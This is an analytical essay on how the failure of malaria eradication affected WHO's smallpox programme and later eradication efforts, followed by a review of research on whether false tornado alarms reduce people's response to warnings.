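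In 1964 an expert committee raised the vaccination target from 80% to 100% of the population, which made the task look even harder. Its members had noticed that smallpox persisted in parts of India where the number of recorded vaccinations exceeded 80% of the population. Assessors in India had already found that this was because many of these vaccinations had not worked, had gone to people who were already vaccinated, or had never taken place. Far fewer than 80% of people were immune, so the Indian figures were not evidence that 80% was too low. The committee's mistake reinforced Candau's doubts, which he would have had even if nobody had ever tried to eradicate malaria.

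Kamradt-Scott suggests other possible reasons for WHO leaders' reluctance. Many had spent their early careers fighting disease-carrying insects and were most comfortable with that work. They may have thought WHO was already stretched to its limit, or been uncertain about the new freeze-dried vaccine, which did not need refrigeration. They may also have been wary of seeming enthusiastic about a Soviet project. These reasons could explain the reluctance without any loss of trust, but Kamradt-Scott also concludes that the failure to eradicate malaria damaged WHO's reputation and its later attempts at eradication.

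Concern for WHO's reputation could also have been a reason to spend more. In April 1963 the director of its South-East Asia office warned Kaul about India's vaccine shortage. He wrote that WHO had pushed the Indian government into a vast campaign and would be responsible if it failed, "if not legally, at least morally". That year his office had $5,000 for supplies and equipment in Afghanistan and $100 for Nepal. The Assembly had already committed WHO to eradication in 1959, so spending little did not protect it from blame.

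The malaria campaign's privileges also caused resentment. In most countries its staff worked outside the health ministry, reported to a national council or the head of state, and earned more than other health workers. Many health officials came to oppose any programme devoted to a single disease, and they were often hostile to smallpox campaigns even when these were part of the ordinary health services. Malaria workers already visited every house and could have looked for smallpox cases or vaccinated people, yet in all but a few countries they refused to do any other work. This resentment and lack of cooperation would have harmed smallpox eradication even if malaria eradication had been on schedule.

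### The low standing of eradication

By the mid-1960s many scientists had given up on eradication as a method. The microbiologist René Dubos made the best-known case against it in *Man Adapting* (1965), a book for general readers. He argued that microbes and people had adapted to each other in intricate ways, and that the effort needed to wipe out a microbe would probably be unwise even where eradication was possible. He also thought human nature would defeat the programmes, because people in most of the world would rather buy a smallpox vaccination certificate than take the vaccine, and would always find a doctor willing to sell one. He predicted that eradication programmes would become "a curiosity item on library shelves".

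Soper published a defence of eradication in the same year, with the word "rehabilitation" in its title. Debate about eradicating further diseases effectively stopped in 1966. By then malaria eradication had disappointed, and so had efforts to eliminate yaws, a disfiguring bacterial disease. Forty-nine countries had started yaws programmes in the 1950s, and only a few of the smaller ones had succeeded.

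This is better evidence of a loss of belief than anything in WHO's budget, because it concerns people with no claim on WHO's money. How much they should have doubted smallpox eradication too depends on whether the causes of malaria eradication's failure also applied to it. Both campaigns had the same sponsor and required large, well-supervised field operations in poor countries. But malaria eradication depended on killing mosquitoes that were becoming resistant to the insecticide. As Manela explains, smallpox passed directly from person to person, had no animal host, and produced visible symptoms in virtually everyone who could spread it. There was also a vaccine with a long record of use. Anyone who knew this had good reason to doubt WHO's management, but much less reason to think that smallpox eradication would fail in the same way.

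Observers also lacked evidence that smallpox eradication was working. Between 1959 and early 1967 the number of infected countries and territories fell from 59 to 31, and the population living in them fell from 1.7 billion to 1.1 billion. Most of this progress came from national campaigns with little outside help. WHO's headquarters did not know how much these countries had achieved, partly because it had made little effort to find out. China, which was not then represented in WHO, had stopped transmission around 1961, but a WHO team did not confirm this until 1978. When governments judged the prospects of eradication in 1966, they therefore knew far more about the setbacks in malaria than about the decline of smallpox.

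### What changed between 1964 and 1966

The first change was inside WHO. Karel Raška, a Czechoslovak epidemiologist who had taken charge of its communicable diseases division, believed smallpox could be eradicated. He argued that rich countries would recover their spending on eradication within three years of success, because they could stop protecting themselves against the disease. He persuaded Candau to create a separate smallpox unit early in 1965, although its only staff were one medical officer, Isao Arita, and a secretary.

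Soviet delegates had complained about slow progress almost every year, and others now joined them. In 1964 Australia, Chile, India, Liberia, the Soviet Union and the United States sponsored a resolution demanding a definite plan. A year later the Soviet delegate, M. A. Akhmeteli, called malaria eradication WHO's "favourite daughter" and smallpox eradication its foster child. The British delegate, George Godber, wanted WHO to concentrate on smallpox instead of a proposed world health research centre. Britain had a direct interest because it had spent $3.8 million controlling outbreaks that travellers brought in during 1962 and 1963.

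In the United States, malaria's difficulties helped the case for eradicating smallpox, because experts who had seen eradication fail concluded that they should choose an easier disease. In 1962 James Watt, who ran the international office of the US Public Health Service, asked members of a professional association which diseases the country should try to eradicate. Manela quotes a reply that global eradication was "almost certainly" possible for smallpox and only "perhaps" possible for malaria. Another reply was that, since nobody had ever deliberately eradicated a human disease, it would be useful to prove just once that it could be done.

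President Lyndon Johnson had political reasons to support smallpox eradication. The Vietnam War was damaging America's reputation in poorer nations, and the United Nations had declared 1965 International Cooperation Year. On 18 May 1965, during the World Health Assembly, the White House announced that the United States was ready to work with other countries to end smallpox by 1975, but it did not guarantee any money.

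The money for smallpox came through a measles programme. The US aid agency had agreed to vaccinate children against measles in 11 countries of western and central Africa, and it asked the Communicable Disease Center, the federal disease-control agency in Atlanta, to provide the technical staff. Donald Henderson, who ran the centre's surveillance section, thought this was a bad plan. Measles vaccine cost $1.75 a dose, and the countries could not afford even 10 cents a dose for yellow fever vaccine, so vaccination would stop when the Americans left. Smallpox vaccine cost only one or two cents a dose. Henderson and his colleagues therefore proposed a joint measles and smallpox programme in 18 countries. It would cost $35 million over five years, while the aid agency had expected to spend $7 million. To Henderson's surprise, President Johnson accepted the proposal in full, and the White House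 announced it in November 1965.

According to the official history, this commitment was less the result of rational policy analysis than a by-product of the measles campaign, accepted reluctantly. The African programme cost an average of $7 million a year, nearly three times the annual smallpox budget that WHO would seek in 1966, although part of the money was for measles.

### The separate request and the three votes

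Candau now had to ask for money he had long avoided requesting. Voluntary contributions would not pay for a serious smallpox campaign, and malaria eradication was already using part of the regular budget. Requesting a large general budget increase risked a divisive debate and the rejection of his whole budget, which the Assembly had always accepted unchanged.

He divided the request into the usual budget, with its usual modest growth, and a separate $2.415 million for smallpox, which the Assembly could accept or refuse. Refusing it would show that governments were less committed to smallpox eradication than their resolutions suggested. The separate sum would cost the United States an extra $801,660 and Britain an extra $165,210. The United States was then spending an estimated $20 million a year on routine smallpox vaccination, and Britain an estimated $650,000.

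WHO's Executive Board, a smaller body that prepares the Assembly's business, considered the plan in January 1966. It supported a special smallpox fund in principle, but most members thought $1 million was enough for the first year. In May, Candau asked the Assembly for the full $2.415 million.

A committee of the Assembly took up the budget while it was still debating a draft resolution that deplored the slow progress of malaria eradication. Delegates therefore had malaria's troubles fresh in their minds, but the French delegate, Eugène Aujaleu, objected for a different reason. He held that WHO's budget should not grow faster than the economies of its main contributors, a view that delegates from industrialised countries often expressed. He suggested a lower ceiling, with about $1 million for smallpox, and thought the programme might establish itself better from a modest start. The United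 States offered a compromise. A proposal needed two-thirds of the votes cast to pass.

| Proposal | Total budget | Smallpox share | For | Against | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | $50.000 million | about $1 million | 18 | 66 | 56 |
| United States | $50.415 million | about $1.4 million | 36 | 54 | 60 |
| Director-General | $51.515 million | $2.415 million | 60 | 26 | 58 |

The positions countries took are hard to explain as a revolt against eradication. The Soviet Union, which had started the smallpox programme and complained for years that WHO neglected it, supported the French ceiling. The United States, whose president had pledged to help end the disease, proposed $1 million less than Candau. Many of the countries that spoke for the full sum were developing countries, which received most of WHO's spending and usually favoured larger budgets. Delegates from western and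 central Africa, where the American programme was about to begin, supported it especially strongly. In the official history's account of the budget debate, no delegate cites malaria as a reason to refuse the money.

Still, nearly all the money in dispute was for smallpox. Without it, all three proposals came to about $49 million, so governments that wanted to hold down spending were choosing to hold it down on smallpox. Many delegates also doubted in private that global eradication was possible. Concern about budget growth was a respectable reason for caution, and some delegates who gave it may have had other reasons.

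Candau's budget would have failed if three delegations had voted no instead of yes, and WHO had never passed a budget by a narrower margin. But both rival proposals gave smallpox at least five times the $200,000 in the ordinary budget, so defeat would probably have meant a smaller or later start rather than none. The American programme in Africa did not depend on the vote. In the interview, Henderson stresses the two-vote margin but also says that the support of the African countries had made a positive decision "a certainty". After the budget passed, delegates expressed general support for the smallpox plan, and the Soviet Union promised 25 million doses of vaccine a year for three years.

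### Two accounts of Candau

Henderson took charge of the smallpox programme in November 1966, with Arita as his colleague. Arita's memoir describes Candau defending the goal of eradication before the Executive Board in 1966 and fighting to strengthen the national campaigns, but Henderson's describes him opposing eradication and working behind the scenes to derail it.

The official history cannot settle the matter, because Henderson wrote it with Arita, the virologist Frank Fenner and two others. Its account of Candau's doubts is much closer to Henderson's version. The letters, budgets and memoranda it cites are more useful than its judgments of character, and they give each man some support. Candau did ask the Assembly for more than twice the sum most of his Board had favoured. But immediately after the Assembly, he told WHO's regional directors in private that he doubted eradication was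 feasible, and warned them against imposing another special programme like malaria's.

His senior staff then weakened the programme the Assembly had just funded. In July 1966 they cut the headquarters unit's travel money from $6,400 to $2,400, its consultants' time from 23 months to 3, and its research budget from $30,000 to $12,000. In August two Assistant Directors-General told the regional offices to be prepared to use smallpox money to strengthen basic health services, which could have absorbed almost any amount. After Raška protested at the cuts and Henderson offered to withdraw as chief, Candau's office restored the funds and approved more staff.

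Supporting a programme in public while obstructing it in private is one sign that leaders are protecting their reputations. It is not conclusive here, because many senior officials sincerely believed that the programme needed little more than proper distribution of vaccine and supplies, and that it could succeed only where basic health services already existed. Staff were later told to leave the ten-year target out of official documents because the outcome was uncertain. That instruction is harder to explain without malaria, for which WHO had also set a ten-year timetable and missed it.

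### How much of the shortage was malaria's doing

According to the official history, trust in WHO's technical judgment and administrative competence steadily eroded as the difficulties of malaria eradication became evident in the mid- to late 1960s. This affected support for smallpox eradication among donor agencies, national governments and the infected countries themselves. The only donor the chapter identifies as refusing because of malaria is UNICEF, whose policy dated from 1962.

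The record of gifts neither confirms nor refutes the claim. From 1958 to 1966 the smallpox account received $27,345 in cash and vaccine worth about $849,000. After the first Soviet donation, gifts peaked in 1964, when malaria eradication was already in trouble and WHO had recently made its emergency appeal. In 1966 governments gave $17,632, not counting vaccine from Switzerland. Gifts had been so small from the beginning that a loss of confidence could not have reduced them by much. It may have kept them from growing, but these figures would not show that.

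Crowding out meets two of the tests set out earlier. The shortage began while malaria eradication still looked successful, and Henderson recalled that other disease programmes suffered as well. It fails the remaining test, because more money for smallpox did not require less for malaria. In 1967, WHO's spending on smallpox rose to $3.1 million, and its spending on malaria also rose, from $13.2 million to $14.2 million. Governments ended the shortage by paying for both, and they could have done so years earlier at modest cost. The refusal of 1953 suggests that many of them had never regarded smallpox as a problem for the whole world to solve. The money and attention that malaria eradication attracted then made it easier to go on neglecting smallpox. Smallpox had been short of money for several years by the time the malaria programme's failure began to damage WHO's credibility.

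## What the malaria failure taught, and what it cost malaria work

The planners of malaria eradication believed that DDT was the only tool they needed and that they just had to apply it properly. Under their standard plan, workers mapped a country, numbered its houses, and then sprayed the inside walls of every building twice a year for three to five years. Staff did not start visiting each house monthly to take blood from anyone who had recently had a fever until late in this "attack phase". Once there was less than one case per 1,000 people, routine spraying stopped and staff tried to find and treat the remaining cases. *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966* describes national plans that varied little between countries, and special manuals just to define the terminology.

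Campaigns rarely used the older methods of draining mosquitoes' breeding sites or treating them with chemicals, and the planners saw no need for research into alternatives to DDT. Wilbur Downs, who had studied malaria in Mexico for six years, recalled a meeting at the country's health ministry in the early 1950s. He warned that the clay in adobe walls absorbed DDT and made it break down faster, and that the habits of the main mosquito species would also cause trouble. Soper grabbed him by the neck and shook him, saying that such talk was holding back the worldwide effort. Soon afterwards, Downs's superiors ended his project.

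Because the search for cases started so late, the planners also had no early check on whether spraying worked. In the United States, a DDT campaign appeared to have ended malaria by the late 1940s. Data collected later showed that older methods had effectively stopped transmission before the campaign began.

In 1967 WHO's expert committee on malaria reported on 42 national programmes. Twelve were making satisfactory progress. In 22, progress was slow and corrective measures were late or inadequate. In the other eight, corrective measures had failed or had not been taken. Two years later WHO's Director-General concluded that the methods were still too laborious, and often too expensive, for developing countries. A revised strategy accepted malaria control where eradication could not be achieved quickly, but kept global eradication as the ultimate goal.

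The planners' mistakes only partly explain the failure. Most of the progress came in countries where the economy was growing quickly or mosquitoes bred for only part of the year. No national programme in sub-Saharan Africa had succeeded before the campaign began. Earlier reporting and more research would have exposed these difficulties sooner, but might not have overcome them.

### What the smallpox planners did differently

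Unlike the malaria plan, the 1966 smallpox plan gave countries principles to adapt instead of fixed procedures, required case reporting from the start, and called for continued research.

It is less certain that the planners made these changes because malaria eradication had failed. The official history draws the contrast, but it appeared in 1988, and Henderson and Arita had helped write both the history and the plan. The reporting system came from the Communicable Disease Center, where Henderson had worked for a decade with Alexander Langmuir, the system's originator. Malaria's troubles may have strengthened the case for the system, but Henderson would probably have proposed it anyway. Candau's lesson has the clearest record from the time. In August 1966 he told American staff bound for Africa that smallpox eradication must belong to each country's general health services and not be "a separate,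 isolated activity", as malaria eradication had been.

The programme's manual encouraged staff to innovate. WHO called it a "draft" because it expected to revise it after field experience, according to *The Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1967-1980*, a chapter of the official history. It never had the staff to do so, but methods still came to differ widely. Henderson and Klepac describe workers in Indonesia who went to schools, held up a picture of a child with smallpox and asked which houses had anyone who looked like that. In Ethiopia, staff used weekly markets, which people walked 10 to 15 miles to reach. In India, where reports of cases usually arrived too late, 130,000 health workers periodically searched every village and eventually every house. They found the country's last case little more than 18 months after the first search.

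*The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980* reports that in 1967 WHO's smallpox staff thought they had fairly good figures on the number of cases. Field investigations soon showed that health services were reporting no more than one case in 20, and later surveys of people with facial pockmarks suggested the figure was only one in 100. With better reporting, teams could go to an outbreak, vaccinate the people around it and look for further cases.

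This change met resistance. Some national programmes copied the malaria campaign's phases and put off surveillance until they had finished mass vaccination. In 1968 WHO's managers stopped distribution of the third international smallpox report because they thought the organisation produced too many reports. After eight weeks of difficult meetings, they allowed a short version to appear in an existing WHO periodical.

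The effect of early reporting also varied by region. Henderson recalls that Kenya, Uganda, Tanzania and Malawi eliminated smallpox with better vaccine before they could set up surveillance and containment. According to the official history, mass vaccination alone would probably have been enough in South America and most of Africa, but not in Bangladesh, India, Indonesia or Pakistan. By 1977 surveillance and containment had become a dogma too. During an emergency in Somalia, some WHO advisers argued that mass vaccination was wrong anywhere, whatever the need.

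Senior WHO staff objected to the research section of the smallpox plan. They believed, as they had with malaria, that existing scientific knowledge was sufficient. To keep the section, the planners had to add a sentence expressing the hope that national funds would pay for many of the projects. WHO's budget for smallpox research in 1967 was $20,000.

Outside laboratories and field staff did most of the research, and their results changed the campaign. Studies in East and West Pakistan found that smallpox spread slowly and in clusters, which made it practical to contain outbreaks one at a time. Even in well-vaccinated populations, 80% to 95% of cases were in people who had never been vaccinated, so programmes could concentrate on first vaccinations instead of repeatedly vaccinating everyone. A new technique using a forked needle allowed the same amount of vaccine to protect about four times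 as many people, and a villager could learn it in 10 to 15 minutes. According to the official history, eradication would have been unlikely without the research done after 1967. That history is the programme's own account and may be too favourable, but the saving in vaccine is easy to verify, and it mattered because vaccine was scarce for years.

The malaria services refused to take on smallpox work in most countries, and in Ethiopia they also kept a smallpox programme from starting until 1971. *Smallpox and Its Eradication*, the official history, explains that national and international malaria staff there feared harm to their own activities. Their programme was still running, so they opposed the new one as a competitor, not because they had lost trust. By late 1975 Ethiopia was the only country where smallpox was still endemic, and teams had to finish the work during a civil war.

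### Whether early success brought in money

In 1966 WHO estimated that smallpox eradication would need $48.5 million in international help over ten years. In the ten years of the plan, WHO and outside donors provided about $77 million. At the rates the official history uses to adjust WHO's spending for inflation, that was worth about $63 million in 1967 dollars, or 30% more than planned. The total for 1967 to 1979 was about $98 million, roughly double the estimate, but it covers three more years and includes a period of high inflation.

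| Period | International help planned ($ million) | International help provided ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1967–1970 | 30.9 | 29.2 |
| 1971–1973 | 13.8 | 17.0 |
| 1974–1976 | 3.8 | 31.0 |
| 1977–1979 | none | 20.8 |

Until 1973, funding was roughly as planned. Almost all of the excess came later, when the planners had expected the work to be nearly finished.

Good early results against smallpox do not seem to have quickly rebuilt donors' trust. *Lessons and Benefits*, a later chapter of the official history, reports that 17 of the 21 countries in the western and central African programme, including some of the poorest and most heavily infected in the world, were free of smallpox within two years. Brazil followed in 1971, and by 1973 the number of countries with endemic smallpox had fallen from 31 to five. Yet in February 1969 Henderson was already warning a colleague that "the honeymoon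 is over with respect to finances". Yearly international spending fell from $7.5 million in 1969 to $5.0 million in 1973, mainly because the American programme in Africa had finished its work and closed. Gifts to WHO's smallpox account grew from $0.2 million in 1967 to $1.3 million in 1973, but gifts for WHO's other work grew much faster.

Large gifts began only in 1974, after the campaign in India proved far harder than expected and WHO made special appeals. Sweden gave more than $9 million for India over three years, and Sweden, Norway and Denmark together gave more than $5 million for Bangladesh. Much of this money came from aid that the three governments had already set aside for those two countries, so the gifts are weak evidence of new faith in eradication.

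By then more people accepted that eradication was feasible, but according to *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, staff still had to appeal in person, often repeatedly, for every contribution. In February 1976, when the only known smallpox in the world was in Ethiopia, Henderson wrote that WHO could not pay for the programme there beyond April or May.

Distrust left over from malaria was only one possible reason. Apart from malaria eradication, WHO had little experience asking governments for donations, and governments were not used to making them. Most delegates to the World Health Assembly came from health ministries, while separate development agencies usually controlled the aid money and often did not know what the Assembly had decided.

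The two main outside donors to malaria eradication differed in their support for smallpox eradication. UNICEF gave the smallpox programme $427,878 between 1967 and 1972 and nothing afterwards, which the official history again attributes to disappointment over malaria. UNICEF withdrew from malaria eradication in the same years, making it the clearest case of a donor that turned against both. The US Agency for International Development also left malaria eradication between 1970 and 1973, but the United States had evidently not given up on eradication as such, since it remained the largest national donor to smallpox eradication, with $25 million by 1979.

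### What malaria work lost

WHO's spending on malaria was still rising in 1968, after the programme's troubles had become public, and reached $14.3 million that year. This counts against the claim by some malaria workers that smallpox eradication had taken their money. Spending fell sharply in 1970, to $10.8 million. WHO's malaria posts fell from 495 to 355 that year, although the organisation's total funds grew by 13%. Malaria's share of those funds was 10%, down from 44% in 1959.

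Voluntary gifts to WHO show most clearly where the damage fell. The table gives their yearly averages in millions of dollars, calculated from figures in *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*.

| Period | Malaria | Smallpox | All other purposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959–1963 | 3.05 | 0.04 | 0.91 |
| 1964–1966 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 1.15 |
| 1967–1970 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 1.65 |
| 1971–1973 | 0.16 | 0.96 | 7.00 |
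| 1974–1976 | 0.65 | 8.17 | 17.99 |
| 1977–1979 | 3.41 | 3.96 | 31.04 |

Gifts for malaria had collapsed by 1964, before most donors were alarmed about the programme, so the collapse is poor evidence of lost trust. Better evidence comes from the period between the mid-1960s and the early 1970s, when gifts for WHO's other work rose sixfold while gifts for malaria hardly recovered. Donors would not have given this way if they had lost confidence in WHO as an organisation. Malaria gifts returned to their old level only in the late 1970s, largely because of $7.1 million given in 1978, and by then the dollar had lost nearly half its value to inflation.

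Governments of countries with malaria probably kept much of the work going. The US aid agency estimated that all sources together spent $1.4 billion on malaria eradication from 1957 to 1967 and another $1.0 to $1.2 billion over the next eight years. Average yearly spending was about the same in both periods, though prices rose by nearly half between 1967 and 1975.

Specialists were harder to replace than money. By 1972 researchers were complaining that there were fewer malariologists and more "eradicationists", and that high hopes for eradication had held back the development of other methods for a decade. Many scientists had moved to other fields before the donors left, while the programme still looked successful, because its leaders said there was little left to discover. When WHO recognised around 1965 that it needed new tools, the people who might have developed them were working on something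 else.

The eradication programme had also weakened its alternative, malaria control. Funders supported only countries that accepted eradication as their goal and followed the standard strategy. By 1958, 63 countries had either started eradication programmes or converted their existing control programmes. When confidence in eradication fell, these countries had no separately funded control programme to return to. UNICEF and the US aid agency phased out their support rather than pay for control, which WHO's revised strategy now recommended in many places.

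The failure therefore seems to have harmed malaria work more than smallpox eradication, much as a retraction harms the retracted paper more than related work. Some of the loss of support was a reasonable response to a method that had stopped working in many countries. The damage to malaria control and research is harder to justify, because neither depended on eradicating the disease.

Eradication did not return as a prominent goal until October 2007, when Bill and Melinda Gates called for it at a meeting in Seattle and WHO's Director-General, Margaret Chan, endorsed the idea. The epidemiologist Perez Yekutiel dates the end of the first campaign to 1973, 34 years earlier. Money for malaria control had returned before 2007, through the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, created in 2002, and an American programme announced in 2005. Malaria workers also had insecticide-treated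 bed nets and new drugs, so they no longer had to ask donors to trust DDT alone.

### How smallpox helped launch polio eradication

Success can also mislead the people planning the next effort. In August 1980, three months after the World Health Assembly declared smallpox eradicated, experts met in Washington to discuss which disease to eradicate next. In their keynote speeches, Henderson and Fenner both said that no other disease was ready. Henderson recalls that the audience did not welcome this, and that neither he nor Fenner was invited to any of the many later meetings on eradication.

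The smallpox programme nevertheless gave polio eradication people and methods as well as a precedent. It had led to a wider vaccination programme, which the Assembly approved in 1974. Ciro de Quadros, who had worked on smallpox in Ethiopia, ran that programme in the Americas and controlled polio so well that in 1985 he proposed eliminating it from the region by 1990. His teams missed that date by only about eight months. In 1988, with the regional campaign still under way, the Assembly adopted a global eradication goal for 2000. James Grant, the director of UNICEF, was one of its main advocates, although his organisation had refused to back another eradication campaign after malaria.

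Henderson calls the 1988 vote to eradicate polio "an emotional rather than a rational decision", taken without a plan or a budget. Polio lacked most of the features that had made smallpox easier to eradicate. One dose of smallpox vaccine gave lasting protection, and teams could carry it through the tropics without refrigeration. Polio vaccine needed several doses and spoiled in the heat. Most people infected with polio have no visible symptoms, so health workers need a laboratory to confirm cases and the virus can circulate unseen for years. In rare cases the oral polio vaccine can itself cause the disease. By 2013 the campaign's leaders had extended their deadline five times, and their planned 12-year effort was in its 25th year.

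## Whether repeated false alarms make people ignore warnings

False alarms are much more common than failed eradication campaigns. In the five years to January 2014, 74% of the US National Weather Service's tornado warnings were false alarms, and researchers can compare places that had many of them with places that had fewer.

In most laboratory experiments, false alarms weaken people's response to later warnings, but evidence from real disasters is mixed. Tornadoes kill more people where the false-alarm ratio is higher, but two surveys of what residents did after a warning gave conflicting results on whether the local ratio affected their response. Most older research on hurricanes, floods and other hazards found no effect on behaviour.

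### Cancelled shocks and simulated storms

Much of this research builds on experiments that the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described in his book *Cry Wolf* (1984). He threatened participants with a painful shock and then cancelled it. Three successive warnings came before the expected shock, and participants had three minutes to protect themselves. Breznitz studied both their fear and their protective behaviour.

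Most of the people who protected themselves did so as soon as Warning A began. Breznitz thought the timing of this decision might explain how fear and protective behaviour were related, so in another experiment he used instructions to control when participants decided. Other experiments varied the pacing of the warnings and the probability of the threat, or tested whether explaining why an alarm had been false restored credibility. According to *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, in the magazine Nautilus, Breznitz found that every false alarm made the warning system seem less trustworthy.

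Breznitz controlled both the threat and the cancellation, so the loss of trust is easier to attribute to false alarms than it would be after a storm. But his participants could not check the warning by looking at the sky, turning on the television or asking a neighbour, as people outside the laboratory usually do before they act. Someone who distrusts a siren may still take shelter because the family next door has done so.

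Later experiments used decisions more like those people face in bad weather. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), whose work Nautilus describes, gave online participants ten seasonal forecasts each, and points to spend on protection against extreme seasons. People whose forecasts were prone to false alarms bought less protection than people with more accurate forecasts. People whose forecasts often missed extreme seasons bought more, whether or not the forecast contained a warning, because they had stopped believing forecasts of safety.

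Unreliable alarms don't necessarily make people stop responding altogether. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) cites an experiment by Bliss in which people responded in proportion to how likely they thought the danger was. It also cites a study by LeClerc and Joslyn in which lowering the false-alarm ratio did not significantly improve compliance with winter weather warnings. Stating the probability of a loss can also reduce the effect of false alarms, as it did in Bolton and Katok's game. The experiments suggest that false alarms can reduce compliance, and that how much they reduce it depends on what else people know.

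### Deaths where false alarms are common

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, looked for a cry-wolf effect in US tornado deaths and injuries between 1986 and 2004. They estimated how casualties varied with the local false-alarm ratio, controlling for factors such as the tornado's strength and how early the warning came. When the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher. The pattern held across different definitions of the local area and different periods for calculating the ratio.

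Simmons and Sutter estimate that the fall in the national false-alarm ratio during those years reduced deaths by 4% to 11%. They found that false alarms and the length of advance warning had effects of about the same size. They concluded that the Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to avoid false alarms. According to Lim and colleagues, the service's emphasis on reducing false alarms has lowered the false-alarm ratio since 2012, but the service also detects a smaller share of tornadoes and gives less advance warning.

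Casualty figures do not depend on anyone's memory, but they do not show whether the people who died had heard the warning and ignored it. Areas with many false alarms may also be more dangerous for other reasons. The Southeast, for example, has many short-lived tornadoes, which may be hard to forecast, and many mobile homes, which give little protection. A statistical analysis can adjust for such differences only as well as it measures them.

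### What residents reported doing

In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) tested this more directly by asking people what they had done. Between 2008 and 2010, their interviewers telephoned households in counties that had recently had a tornado or a tornado warning. They completed 804 interviews about 17 events, each within about a month of the event. They asked whether people had taken any protective action and how common false alarms were in their area. The researchers then compared the answers with each county's false-alarm ratio over three years.

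Most people greatly underestimated how often false alarms occurred. On a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (all the time), 65% chose 1 or 2, although most of the areas had official false alarm ratios above 50%. After Trainor and colleagues controlled for other factors, the actual ratio did not predict people's impression of it, and that impression did not predict whether they had acted.

The actual ratio did predict action. If one county's ratio was ten percentage points higher than another's, the odds that a resident had done anything in response were about 18% lower. For example, if 70% of people responded in the county with the lower ratio, about 66% would respond in the other. The same ten-point difference went with about 39% lower odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing. But the odds of acting differed as much between households with and without an emergency plan as between counties whose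 ratios were nearly 40 points apart.

Trainor and colleagues call this the first quantitative evidence of a direct link between false-alarm ratios and protective behaviour, but urge significant caution in interpreting it. The link is puzzling because people have so little idea what the ratio is. The Weather Service does not tell the public when a warning was false, or publicise its yearly ratios. Residents may learn from experience to take warnings less seriously, even if they cannot say how often the warnings have been wrong. Or the counties may differ in some other way that affects both false alarms and behaviour.

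The second explanation is hard to rule out because the 804 people lived in only 17 counties, so there were at most 17 different ratios to compare. The counties ranged from rural Oklahoma to the Bronx, and people in such different places probably treat tornado warnings differently regardless of their experience of false alarms. Trainor and colleagues controlled for the number of tornadoes in each county and people's past experience of them, but a few unusual counties could still have produced the result. Only 11% of the sampled households gave an interview, and 31% of interviewees were over 65, compared with 13% of the counties' populations.

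Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed more people in a smaller region. In July and August 2016, they ran four online surveys in 12 southeastern states, with 4,162 participants. After removing unreliable responses, they had about 4,050 left, including 995 from people in mobile homes. They used postcodes to match each person to their county's record of tornado warnings over the previous five years.

On average, about 87% of the tornado warnings in participants' counties had been false alarms, but people asked to estimate the local ratio put it at 39%. The actual and perceived ratios were practically uncorrelated. Unlike Trainor and colleagues, Lim and colleagues found that the actual ratio did not predict whether people had taken protective action. People were slightly more likely to have acted if they thought false alarms were more common, or if they thought tornado alerts were more accurate.

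| Study | Measure of response | Higher actual false-alarm ratio | Higher perceived false-alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Deaths and injuries, 1986–2004 | More deaths and injuries | Not measured |
| Trainor and colleagues | Reported action after 17 events, 2008–2010 | Less action, especially sheltering | No significant difference |
| Lim and colleagues | Reported action in four surveys, 2016 | No significant difference | Slightly more action |

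### Why the results differ

Chance probably does not fully explain the disagreement between the surveys. Lim and colleagues' published figures imply that a false-alarm ratio ten points higher is unlikely to lower the odds of acting by more than about 6%, if their statistical assumptions hold. Trainor and colleagues' central estimate was an 18% reduction. Both figures are less certain than they look because respondents in the same county share one ratio, so their answers are not independent evidence of its effect. This is a greater problem for Trainor and colleagues' estimate, which relied on few counties.

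The surveys also measured different kinds of action. Trainor and colleagues found the largest difference in sheltering, the response that best protects people from a tornado. Lim and colleagues counted any physical response, including collecting supplies. If false alarms lead people to gather a torch and a radio but stay out of the shelter, the change would show up in Trainor's survey but might not in Lim's. Fewer people sheltering would also be consistent with the higher death rates that Simmons and Sutter found. Only survivors can answer surveys, and they may have been more likely to act on the warning than the people who died.

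Differences between counties' false alarm ratios may have been too small for people in the Southeast to notice. About 30% of Lim and colleagues' participants lived in counties where every tornado warning in five years had been false. The average county had between 12 and 13 warnings in that time. With that many warnings, a county with a ratio of 85% would have had about two followed by a tornado and a county at 100% would have had none, so residents of the two might reasonably behave alike. We can infer little from this result about what would happen if the ratio fell to 30%.

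The perceived ratio has a different weakness, because taking shelter may affect how people remember false alarms. Someone who spends half an hour in a basement for nothing has a reason to remember it, while someone who ignored the warning may never find out whether a tornado formed. This could explain why people who reported more false alarms in Lim and colleagues' surveys were more likely to have acted. But Lim and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Jauernic and Van Den Broeke in which people who thought false alarms were more common were less likely to seek shelter. Neither result shows whether people's beliefs changed their behaviour.

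### When a false alarm looks like a near miss

The official ratio also lumps together very different experiences. The Weather Service counts a warning as false if the tornado strikes outside the warned area or period, or if the agency cannot confirm the tornado. A family that hears a siren, shelters and later sees that a tornado has wrecked a town ten miles away may think the warning was good. This is a *near miss*, in which the danger was real but narrowly failed to reach the people warned. The same family might judge a siren under a clear sky very differently, although both warnings raise the ratio equally.

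Trainor and colleagues asked people what the term "false alarm" meant to them. About 41% described a warning that was justified but did not come true, such as one for a funnel cloud that never touched down. Another 35% described an unjustified warning, ranging from a spotter's mistake to a deliberate lie. About 7% thought of a test or a faulty siren, and 2% said there was no such thing as a false tornado alarm. People's definitions did not predict whether they took protective action. But many people said, without being asked, whether the warner was to blame, which the official false alarm ratio does not measure.

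Trainor and colleagues saw their results as support for a proposal in *False alarms and close calls* (Barnes and colleagues, 2007) to place warnings on a continuum instead of sorting them into hits and misses. Such a scale would separate errors from reasonable forecasts that failed because the weather was uncertain. It might also explain some of the disagreement between the tornado studies. If most false alarms in one county are near misses and most in another are groundless, residents of the two counties may respond differently even though the official false alarm ratios match. None of the three studies measured this.

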